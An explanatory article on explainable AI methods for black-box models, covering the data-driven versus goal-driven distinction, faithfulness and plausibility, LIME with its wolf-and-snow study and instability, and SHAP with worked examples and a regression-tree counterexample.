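# Data-driven explainable AI: methods for explaining black-box machine learning models

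## What data-driven explanation is

Data-driven explainable AI is the study of why a trained machine learning model turns a given input into a given output. The model may turn a loan application into a score, a chest X-ray into a diagnosis, or a paragraph of text into a prediction of the next word. Developers want explanations so they can find the model's errors. People who have to act on the output, or who bear its consequences, want them so they can judge whether to trust it.

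Older systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied rules that people had written, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A machine learning model has no such list, because a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down what the parameters mean. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks, and in the 2010s public concern about biased models in credit and criminal sentencing probably added to the demand for explanations.

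### A loan score as a function

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, define a model as a function *b* that maps an input *x* to an output *y*, so that *b*(*x*) = *y*. The input consists of features. A feature is one input variable, such as a person's age, a word in a message or a pixel in an image. Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants on four features and refuses anyone who scores below 500. A very simple model would be a weighted sum:

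score = 560 + 0.05 × monthly income − 0.01 × debt + 10 × years in job − 60 × missed payments

One applicant earns 2,400 a month, owes 9,000, has held her job for one year and has missed two payments. Her score is 560 + 120 − 90 + 10 − 120 = 480, and the bank refuses her. Here the weights explain the refusal. Each missed payment lowers the score by 60 points, and with one fewer she would have scored 540.

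Many explanations take the form of a feature attribution, a list with one number per feature for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. These contributions must be measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. For example, the baseline could be an applicant with an income of 3,000, a debt of 5,000, five years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 710. The refused applicant scores 230 points lower, with 30 points attributed to income, 40 to debt, 40 to the short time in the job and 120 to the missed payments. The missed payments would contribute 0 points if the baseline applicant had also missed two payments, even though the model and the refused applicant would be the same.

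Suppose the bank now replaces the sum with a small neural network that has two layers of 100 units each and 10,701 parameters in total. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on only if it is positive, so which units are active depends on all four features together. The effect of a missed payment on the score therefore varies with the applicant's income and debt, and no single weight represents that effect. The weights are also the same for every applicant, so they alone cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused. The code is even less informative, because it is just a loop of multiplications and additions that could sort e-mail if it were given different weights.

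This network is a black-box model, a trained model whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by readers' lack of technical training, and by the character and scale of machine learning itself. Each calls for a different remedy. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. Publishing such a model would end the secrecy, but if it were a network like the bank's, readers would have its 10,701 numbers and still be unable to follow how it reaches its output.

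The same survey cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which three major American credit bureaus gave 29% of consumers scores that differed by at least 50 points. Since the same person can receive different scores from different systems, an explanation of a score has to cover the system as well as the applicant.

Even a model with high accuracy needs such an account. Guidotti and colleagues retell a story, possibly invented, about an army that trained a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well on the test photographs but badly in the field, because the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and those of enemy tanks on overcast days. The brightness of the sky was a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the world. The test photographs were collected in the same way, so the test score could not reveal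 the mistake, but an explanation showing that the classifier relied on the sky might have.

### Where the label comes from

The term "data-driven explainable AI" comes from *Explainable Agents and Robots* (2019), a review by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues of work on machines that explain their behaviour to the people around them. Most earlier reviews had dealt with black-box algorithms. To distinguish that work from their own subject, Anjomshoae and colleagues called it data-driven and theirs goal-driven. They referred readers interested in data-driven explanation to three existing surveys, including one by Guidotti and colleagues. *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* drew the same distinction later that year.

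A data-driven explanation is an account of how a model's input, training data or internal workings led to its output. A goal-driven explanation, also called explainable agency, is an agent's or robot's account of its behaviour to a user, usually in terms of its goals and beliefs. If a delivery robot stops at a door, a data-driven explanation might mark the part of the camera image that produced the output "obstacle", while a goal-driven one might be the sentence "I am waiting for someone to come through." The case for goal-driven explanations is that, as Anjomshoae and colleagues point out, people readily attribute intentions to machines and make up an explanation when they get none. The made-up explanation becomes part of their mental model, their own picture of how the system works. Both kinds of explanation can involve machine learning. The review included agents that learn, including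 those that use reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses trial and reward to improve its policy (the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation).

### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort the data-driven literature by the problem each method solves. The model explanation problem is to find a readable model *c* that imitates the whole black box *b*. For example, an analyst feeds *b* a set of applicants *X*, records the scores and fits to them a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the features. In the survey's notation, *c* = *f*(*b*, *X*), where *f* is the procedure that produces *c*. The explanation is the tree or something condensed from it, such as a ranking of the features.

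Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which a model's output matches the true outcome, and fidelity is the percentage in which the stand-in's output matches the black box's. If the bank's network is right about 900 of 1,000 test applicants and the tree agrees with the network on 950, the network's accuracy is 90% and the tree's fidelity is 95%. The refused applicant may still be among the 50 on which the tree and the network disagree, in which case the tree explains a different decision from the one the bank made.

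The outcome explanation problem concerns only her case. The stand-in is now *c* = *f*(*b*, *x*), built for a single input *x*, and it must match the network's output only for applicants similar to her. The explanation may be one branch of a decision tree, such as "if income is under 2,500 and more than one payment was missed, the loan is refused."

In model inspection, the analyst looks for a picture or text that shows one property of *b* without using a stand-in, such as how the average score changes as debt rises or which units in a network are responsible for certain decisions. In transparent box design, the bank uses no black box and trains a readable model on its records from the start. The four-weight formula above would be one such model.

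Researchers use three further distinctions, which apply to all of these problems. The first is between global explanations, which cover the whole model, and local explanations, which cover one prediction. The two can differ and both be correct, because a feature that has little effect across all applicants may still decide the outcome for one of them.

A post hoc explanation is computed after training for a model that was not built to be readable. Other models are readable by design, and the survey lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised kinds. These are readable only when they are small, since a person can follow a sum with four weights but not one with four thousand. Researchers therefore often measure complexity roughly by a tree's depth or the number of non-zero weights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently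 interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any post hoc method. Its example is attention, the weights by which some language-processing networks combine parts of a text. Researchers had taken these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

The last distinction is how much access to the model a method needs. Some methods only query the model on chosen inputs and learn from the outputs, so they work on any model, including one that its owner keeps secret. Others need the internals, such as the activity of the units or the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes. Guidotti and colleagues remark that changes to an image too small for people to notice can flip a deep network's label. A method that queries the model with randomly varied inputs may therefore collect outputs that are not typical of the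 model on ordinary images.

### Faithfulness and understanding

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes the same danger in current systems, where a plausible explanation can make an error in the output harder to detect.

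An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model works. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

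Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This is doubtful, because if income and debt rise and fall together among a bank's customers, one model could rely on income and another on debt and still agree on every customer. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. Tests based on it are better at exposing an unfaithful method than at confirming a faithful one, because confirmation would require checking a very large number of inputs.

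The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It supports the erasure test, which removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. In the bank's network the contributions are not independent, so an erasure test there gives rougher evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that this assumption is true. They also think that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They instead ask for degrees of faithfulness, such as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. There is not yet a universally accepted way to measure those degrees. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem,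 because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

Whether a person understands an explanation is also a separate matter. A printout of all 10,701 parameters is faithful to the bank's network, but no applicant would learn anything from it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also distinguishes understanding from plausibility, and attributes the failures it examines to how well users understand the model's reasoning, regardless of what they find convincing.

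The usual test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and predict the model's output. Doing well requires an explanation that carries information about the output and a reader who can use it, but the explanation need not be faithful. For example, if a display turned red whenever the bank's model refused someone, participants would predict every refusal without knowing anything about the reasons.

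### From classifiers to language models

Most of these definitions date from a time when the typical model was a classifier, which assigns an input to one of a few categories. The field has since widened. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most methods for explaining only a model's output, and calls for explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the model's quality as well.

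Language models have changed the subject more. Such a model is still a function from a text to a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, but it can also write what looks like an explanation of its own answer. Plausible explanations are therefore easy to produce, and the 2026 thesis warns that fluent ones can fail to capture the computations behind an output. Other researchers look inside the network for features, which are patterns of activity that they can match to a concept, or generate descriptions of that activity in ordinary language. These methods have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

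Language models now also run as agents that call tools and act over many steps, so a failure may lie in a sequence of actions rather than a single output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) compared explanation methods on an ordinary classification task and on two benchmarks for agents. On the classification task, feature attribution ranked the features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though an unfaithful method can also be consistent. On the agent benchmarks, attribution could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but it could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run.

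Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check the log of each run against a list of possible faults, without showing it whether the run had succeeded. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This result depends on how accurately the language model identified faults, and a fault that is common in failed runs need not have caused the failures. But the logs record each action and what followed it, which a score for each input feature leaves out.

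## LIME and the wolf classifier that looked for snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a post hoc method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It switches off parts of the input at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, using that model's weights as the explanation.

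### From random deletions to a list of weights

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are super-pixels, or connected patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present. The black box may work with something different, such as long strings of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation will still be about words.

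LIME then makes several thousand altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches in a photograph. The black box scores every copy, and each copy receives a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *x* is the original input, *z* is the altered copy and *D* measures the distance between them. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is small, only copies almost identical to the original have much influence.

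The last step is to fit the linear model. With *b* for the black box, *c* for the readable stand-in and *z*′ for the list of ones and zeros that describes *z*, the weighted squared loss is

*L*(*b*, *c*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × (*b*(*z*) − *c*(*z*′))²

and LIME looks for the stand-in that minimises

*L*(*b*, *c*, π) + Ω(*c*)

The second term, Ω, measures complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the linear model uses at most *K* parts and to infinity if it uses more, so *K* strictly limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the selected parts.

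Suppose a classifier scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive) and is given the review "Funny, not boring". The scores below are invented. Keeping or deleting each of the three words gives only eight versions of the review, so there is no need to sample. *D*² is the number of deleted words, and σ is about 1.2, so each deletion halves the weight.

| Words left | Score (invented) | Weight |
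|---|---|---|
| funny, not, boring | 80 | 1 |
| not, boring | 65 | 1/2 |
| funny, boring | 30 | 1/2 |
| funny, not | 55 | 1/2 |
| funny | 65 | 1/4 |
| not | 40 | 1/4 |
| boring | 15 | 1/4 |
| (none) | 50 | 1/8 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted loss, allowing for a constant, is

score ≈ 23.3 + 30 × "not" + 15 × "funny" + 5 × "boring"

For the full review it gives 73.3, while the classifier gives 80. For "funny, not" it gives 68.3 instead of 55, and the square of that error is given half weight. If *K* is 2, LIME drops "boring" and reports "not" at +30 and "funny" at +15.

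On its own, "not" lowers the score from 50 to 40, and it raises the score only when "boring" is also present. A sum of separate weights can't express that, so someone who reads this explanation might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "not" as praise. The weights also depend on the neighbourhood. If all eight versions counted equally, the weight of "not" would fall to 20 and that of "boring" would change from +5 to −5, even though the classifier and the review would be the same.

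To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on models when they already knew which words each model used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used, though these models were simple enough to read without LIME.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

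Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to know whether explanations help people when test accuracy is misleading. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

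The researchers removed many of these spurious features by hand and trained a second classifier, which had a lower test accuracy of 88.6%. They then collected 819 new web pages for each class. The original classifier scored 57.3% on these pages and the second scored 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier and did best with LIME, but they also did well with a cruder method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment did not test how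 well people would have chosen from the documents alone.

In a further experiment, workers improved the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each looked at ten documents with explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds of marking behind each of these took just under 11 minutes in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers had seen them.

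### Which examples to show

These experiments depended on which documents people saw, since nobody will read an explanation for every input. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, a method for choosing a small, varied set of documents. It first explains every document and gives each word *j* an importance *I*ⱼ, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all documents. The value of a set is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its documents' explanations. If "Posting" already appears in the explanation of one document in the set, a second document explained by "Posting" adds no value for that word.

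Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large collections, so the method repeatedly adds the document that increases the set's value the most. Because a document never adds more value to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it (submodularity), the resulting set has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The crowd workers chose between classifiers much better with these documents than with random ones. When removing words, they deleted 200 on average, compared with 157 for random documents.

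The method doesn't carry over directly to photographs, because the seventh patch of one picture doesn't correspond to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem open. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses it by adding up attributions over meaningful regions of many images. In tests on a synthetic dataset and a real one, the resulting tables revealed spurious features present in only a small fraction of the images.

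### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known example of LIME comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 new photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

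The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which left only the most influential patches visible, and answered again.

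| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change, although no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. The study can't show how often LIME would expose an unplanned fault, because the researchers planted this one and made it the only thing that distinguished the two errors from the correct predictions. Almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Later accounts often don't mention that the fault was planted. For example, the instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe a model that learned the wrong cue because most of its wolf pictures "happened to include snowy scenes".

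The fault in the newsgroup data arose by accident when the data was collected, but it was just as easy to recognise, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A bank analyst who sees that a loan model relies on postcode has a harder judgement to make, because postcode might be a legitimate sign of risk, a stand-in for race, or both.

Harder tests have given weaker results. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted backgrounds much as the wolf study had, with all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest. Some participants still recommended the faulty model after seeing explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people and warned only some of them that a dog-breed classifier might rely on a spurious feature. Unwarned participants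 gave the faulty model a median recommendation of 3 out of 5 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested, and 4 when they saw no explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

Neither result is direct evidence about LIME, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did test LIME, using an algorithm in place of people to detect from explanations whether two features carried the same information. The algorithm was right 55% to 57% of the time with LIME, close to guessing, and 75% to almost 100% of the time with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022)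 cites a study in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident. LIME did not help them, but it helped to see the weights of a single linear model that imitated the language model on all reviews.

### Different runs, different explanations

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues measured this on artificial data with eight features in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and a different rule based on three features determined the label in each group. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group.

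The selected features varied from run to run. LIME also tended to select global features, which divided the cases into groups, over local features, which determined the label within a group. For numerical features, LIME draws random values around the case instead of switching features off. When Zhang and colleagues made the spread of these values ten times smaller for one case, LIME selected the three local features. The experiment is not an exact test of faithfulness, because the forest may have learned the rules only approximately. On a model trained to imitate the criminal risk score COMPAS, however, LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age.

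Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that the weighting by closeness was the main cause of LIME's instability on images, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to protect against sampling noise. The default kernel width for images is 0.25. If a photograph has 20 patches, a typical copy has about ten switched off and a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with a single patch off has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and the chance of drawing a copy with at most one patch off is about 1 in 50,000. Almost all the samples therefore have virtually no effect on the explanation. LIME's software also penalises large coefficients, and because the samples have so little influence, this penalty pulls the whole explanation towards zero.

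Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each run. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two runs had about 11 of their 20 patches in common, an overlap of about 0.4 (shared patches divided by distinct patches in the two lists).

A wider kernel makes the runs agree more, but the linear model then has to fit copies that are less like the original. In the experiments in *OptiLIME* (2020), stability rose with the kernel width while the fit to the black box fell. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the width can easily reverse an explanation, as happened to "boring" in the film review. There is still no accepted rule for choosing the width. According to *Green LIME* (2025), it is difficult or even impossible to set a reasonable one without knowing the shape of the black box's function, which the user doesn't know.

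Some of LIME's problems would remain even with more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so switching patches on or off cannot represent it. LIME's explanation also depends on how it switches patches off. If it replaces patches with black, a black object that the model relies on will look the same on or off, and LIME will give it no weight.

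### Repairs

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list 48 variants of LIME that try to fix these problems. Most change how LIME draws its samples or what kind of stand-in model it fits. DLIME, an early variant, removes the randomness by taking neighbours from the training data, so its explanations don't vary between runs. But Tan and colleagues point out that those neighbours may not be close enough to give a good local fit.

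Their own method, GLIME, samples close copies more often and then counts all copies equally. In the film review, that would mean keeping each word with a probability of 2/3. With unlimited samples, this version gives the same answer as LIME, but in their tests it needed only 200 to 400 samples to become stable. At the default width, however, their formula would keep each patch of a photograph with a probability of about 0.9999999, so 400 samples of a 20-patch photograph would almost certainly be 400 unaltered copies. Repeated runs would then agree but provide no information about the patches. Tan and colleagues therefore also measured how well the linear models fitted the black box. LIME's fit was close to zero at small widths. The GLIME versions, some of which add random noise to the photograph instead of switching patches off, fitted better.

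Other variants replace the linear model with a more flexible one, such as a small decision tree, which could represent "not boring" as a combination of words. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees that are themselves neural networks, and still lists instability and the tuning of the neighbourhood as problems of the general approach. *ABLE* (2025) keeps a simple local model but builds it from adversarial pairs, which use small changes to push an input across the boundary between two outputs.

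It is hard to say which repair works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the variants, and many papers had compared their method only with the original LIME. There was also no standard set of tests, so researchers could choose measures that suited their own method.

Some of the difficulty may come from fitting a linear model locally. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider models that apply different formulas in different regions. Suppose a bank's model scores homeowners on income and debt, and tenants on years in the job and missed payments. To explain a homeowner's score, LIME creates altered copies of her data, some of which describe tenants. LIME can then give weight to years in the job, although the model never used it to score her. Amoukou and Brunel show that LIME has trouble finding the right features in such cases, and that Shapley values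 have the same fault even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, groups cases for which the same features matter and gives each case its group's average importances. To measure importance, it trains new models with and without each feature and compares how well they predict the true outcome. They report more accurate attributions than LIME's. But the homeowner would learn how useful her debt is for predicting repayment among people like her, which may differ from how the bank's existing model used it.

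## Shapley values worked out on a small regression tree

LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction they explain. For the film review "Funny, not boring", LIME's linear model gave a score of 73.3, while the classifier gave 80. Shapley values are attributions that always add up exactly. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players.

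### Dividing up the score of a review

Suppose we add the three words of the review to an empty text one at a time. The empty text scores 50 and the full review scores 80, so there are 30 points to divide among the words. We credit each word with the change in the score when we add it. That change can depend on which words are already there, so a word's Shapley value is its average change over all six possible orders.

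"Funny" adds 15 points in every order. "Not" lowers the score by 10 if it joins before "boring" and raises it by 50 if it joins after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is the average, +20. "Boring" lowers the score by 35 if it joins before "not" and raises it by 25 if it joins after, so its value is −5. The three values add up to 30.

In general, let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *n* features in total, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

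φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For "not" and the set {boring}, the fraction is 1/6, because only one of the six orders begins with "boring" followed by "not".

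The usual argument for this formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in the survey preprint *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that always add the same amount. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never adds anything. Additivity requires that if *v* is the sum of two functions, each feature's value for *v* is the sum of its values for those functions.

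The review shows why these axioms allow only one answer. Its score is the sum of 50 points for the empty text, 15 for "funny", −10 for "not", −35 for "boring" and a bonus of 60 when "not" and "boring" are both present. Each word receives its own amount, and by symmetry "not" and "boring" share the bonus equally, so "not" receives −10 + 30 = 20 and "boring" receives −35 + 30 = −5. Any *v* breaks down into parts like these, so the axioms determine a single answer in every case. The equal split is still a convention, since nothing in the classifier assigns half of the bonus to either word.

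### SHAP and the problem of absent features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They also proved that, once *v* is fixed, only Shapley values give explanations of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the feature numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means that absent features receive zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's attribution does not fall.

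This proof does not determine what *v* should be. An analyst can delete a word from a review, but a loan model needs some number for every applicant's income. SHAP therefore averages over the features that are absent:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *b*(*X*) | *X* agrees with *x* on the features in *S* ]

Here *b* is the black box, *x* is the input to be explained and *X* is a random input from the baseline data. When *S* is empty, *v* is the average output. The SHAP values of the features add up to the output for *x* minus that average.

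There are two ways to take this average. Independent averaging fixes the known features at their values and draws the absent ones from the data as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Conditional averaging draws the absent features only from cases that match the known ones. The two methods can give different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and in the data both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. Independent averaging gives the first feature the whole difference of 1/2. Conditional averaging gives each feature 1/4, because knowing either one reveals the other.

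Conditional averaging can therefore credit a feature that the model never uses. Independent averaging avoids this, but it requires the model to score inputs that don't occur in the data, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 25 years in her job. The training data barely constrains the model's output for such an applicant, yet that output still affects the explanation. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but assume independence in their main approximations because conditional averages are hard to estimate.

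Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's explanations of simple models. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them got right. The Shapley values for the men are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that SHAP's division seems fair to people who already understand the model, but it doesn't show that people can use SHAP values to understand a model they don't know.

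### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

An exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A copy with *k* of the *n* features present receives the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the linear model must match the black box exactly in those two cases. For the film review, each of the other six versions has a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is

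score = 50 + 15 × "funny" + 20 × "not" − 5 × "boring"

The coefficients are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that they always are if the fit uses every subset. With ten features, a copy with one feature present or one absent has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five present has about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to a nearly empty copy, but Kernel SHAP gives it as much as a nearly complete one. In practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the subsets, so its results also contain random error.

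Tree SHAP is a faster method for decision trees and models that combine many of them. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values without listing all the subsets. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows in proportion to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth. One version averages over an absent feature using the proportions of training examples that took each branch, and another uses a separate reference dataset. The two versions can give different values when features are correlated, so two analysts may report different SHAP values for the same prediction.

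### The tree

SHAP values can be misleading even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a regression tree that has two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when feature 2 is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), whose output is 1. All four possible inputs are equally likely, so independent and conditional averaging give the same result.

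| Known features | Inputs to average over | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 3/4 |
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. Its score is therefore

φ₁ = 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

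Feature 2 raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second:

φ₂ = 1/2 × (5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/4

The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the output and the average, as they should. But feature 1 alone determines the output for this input, because as long as it is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. SHAP still gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1/4.

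The zero is easier to understand if each of the four inputs is used in turn as the only baseline. The SHAP values are the averages of the resulting Shapley values.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 raises the output compared with (0, 0) and lowers it compared with (0, 1), and the two effects cancel out. Feature 2's credit comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where feature 1 is 0 and feature 2 affects the output.

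The tree belongs to a family that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) describe in *The Explanation Game*. For any nonzero α, the tree outputs 1 − 6α at (0, 0), 1 + 2α at (0, 1), and 1 when feature 1 is 1. SHAP then gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of α, so feature 2 can have an arbitrarily large score despite being irrelevant. The tree above has α = 1/4.

An exact zero depends on carefully chosen outputs. If the output at (0, 0) were −1 instead of −1/2, feature 1 would score 1/16 and feature 2 would score 5/16, so the ranking would still be wrong for someone who wants to know which feature determines the output. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model, whose output never jumps, in which the feature that matters scores 0 and the other scores 1/2. These constructed examples prove that the problem can occur in many kinds of model, but they don't show how often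 it occurs in models trained on real data.

### A score based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to *v* rather than to the Shapley formula, because an average output doesn't show whether a set of features determines the prediction. They base their alternative on logic-based explanation, which derives explanations from statements that hold for every possible input.

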